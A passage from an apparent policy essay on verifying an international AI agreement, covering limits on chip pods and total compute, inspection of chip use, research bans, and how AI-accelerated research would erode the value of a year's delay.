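| Fine-tuning and small training runs | Untouched | Untouched within a pod |
| Synthetic data and distillation | Untouched | Hardly slowed |
| Better algorithms | Small experiments untouched | Large tests blocked, small ones untouched |
| Research by AI agents | Untouched | Mostly untouched |

### What would close the gaps?

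Shrinking pods would limit what each one can train. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. They also have too little memory to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in the usual way. Smaller pods could still generate the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on, as long as the model fits in their memory, though they make large models more expensive to serve.

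Limits on total computing restrict RL more directly, because they apply wherever the chips are. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts RL as training, along with any later work on a model that existed before the treaty. Composer 2.5 would have been far over the treaty's limit for such further training. Its base model uses 32 billion weights for each token. If Moonshot, the base model's developer, trained it on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, that took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. If the 85 percent figure is right, Cursor then used nearly six times that amount, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 160 times the proposed limit.

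Inspectors would have to count the attempts as well as the updates. At the ratio in *INTELLECT-2*, counting only the updates would allow RL runs 5.5 times as large as intended. Inspectors would also have to add up successive rounds of training on the same model. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limits would have to fall at the same rate to hold capabilities steady. The draft treaty would let the head of its inspection agency change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless member governments approved it.

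Enforcing those limits requires checks on what the chips are running. In one kind of check that Clymer describes, inspectors rerun a sample of the operator's declared requests, measure how much computing they need, and compare the result with the capacity of the site's chips. Clymer wants such checks to account for more than 95 percent of that capacity, which would leave little for secret training. The original essay said that nobody had yet demonstrated this, but a later note predicted that some of the methods would be prototyped within months.

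These checks are politically difficult because rerunning requests normally requires access to the model's weights, which companies and governments want to keep secret. Clymer says researchers are working on ways to keep the sensitive part of a model private. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a trusted server for loading models. It would keep new versions out of the declared pods, but it would not stop an approved model from doing AI research, because that research would look like any other inference.

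To stop the progress that doesn't depend on large training runs, an agreement would need to restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues would ban work that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and they point to earlier restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The draft treaty's definition of the methods used to build frontier models covers training algorithms, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data. It excludes prompting and other techniques that leave the weights unchanged, so some improvements through inference would remain legal.

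Research bans would be the hardest part to enforce. A new algorithm may be only a few pages long, and a researcher can test it on hardware that nobody monitors. Auditors and whistleblowers could uncover a large program inside a company, but probably not every small team. A ban could still slow progress by keeping leading researchers from publishing, hiring and working together openly.

### Would a delay of about a year be worth it?

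Clymer thinks strict checks on chip use would probably delay progress by at least a year if governments introduce them early enough and AI is not already speeding up research. That estimate does not apply to link limits alone, which Clymer considers much weaker. Some treaty drafters have decades in mind, but governments could use even a year to develop better verification. If the first checks took a year to install and then held for another year, engineers would have two years to work on it. Clymer thinks that by then they might have security features built into chips, which would be harder to defeat.

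The year would also give safety researchers time to study existing models before stronger ones arrived, and governments time to negotiate. Even an imperfect measure could therefore be useful if it led to a stronger one, but it would be much less useful if governments treated it as the final agreement and stopped working on verification.

The case weakens if AI is already doing much of the research. Suppose AI made algorithmic research five times as fast. One year would then bring five years of threefold efficiency gains, or a factor of 243. One pod's yearly computing would equal about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at today's efficiency, close to what xAI used for Grok 4. The gain would probably be smaller, because experiments take time and chips no matter how quickly AI agents think of them. But even if research only doubled in speed, a year's delay would give governments only about as much protection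 as six months does now.

Faster research could also help the defenders, since AI agents could design verification systems and study safety. But governments would still need to negotiate, manufacture equipment and send inspectors into buildings, and AI would probably speed up those jobs much less than writing code. Faster research would therefore tend to favor developers over the governments trying to restrain them.

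This may soon be a practical problem. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median estimates for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, and several forecasters have since moved their estimates earlier. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Governments that want a useful year of delay would do better to prepare the checks now than to wait until AI agents do most of the research.
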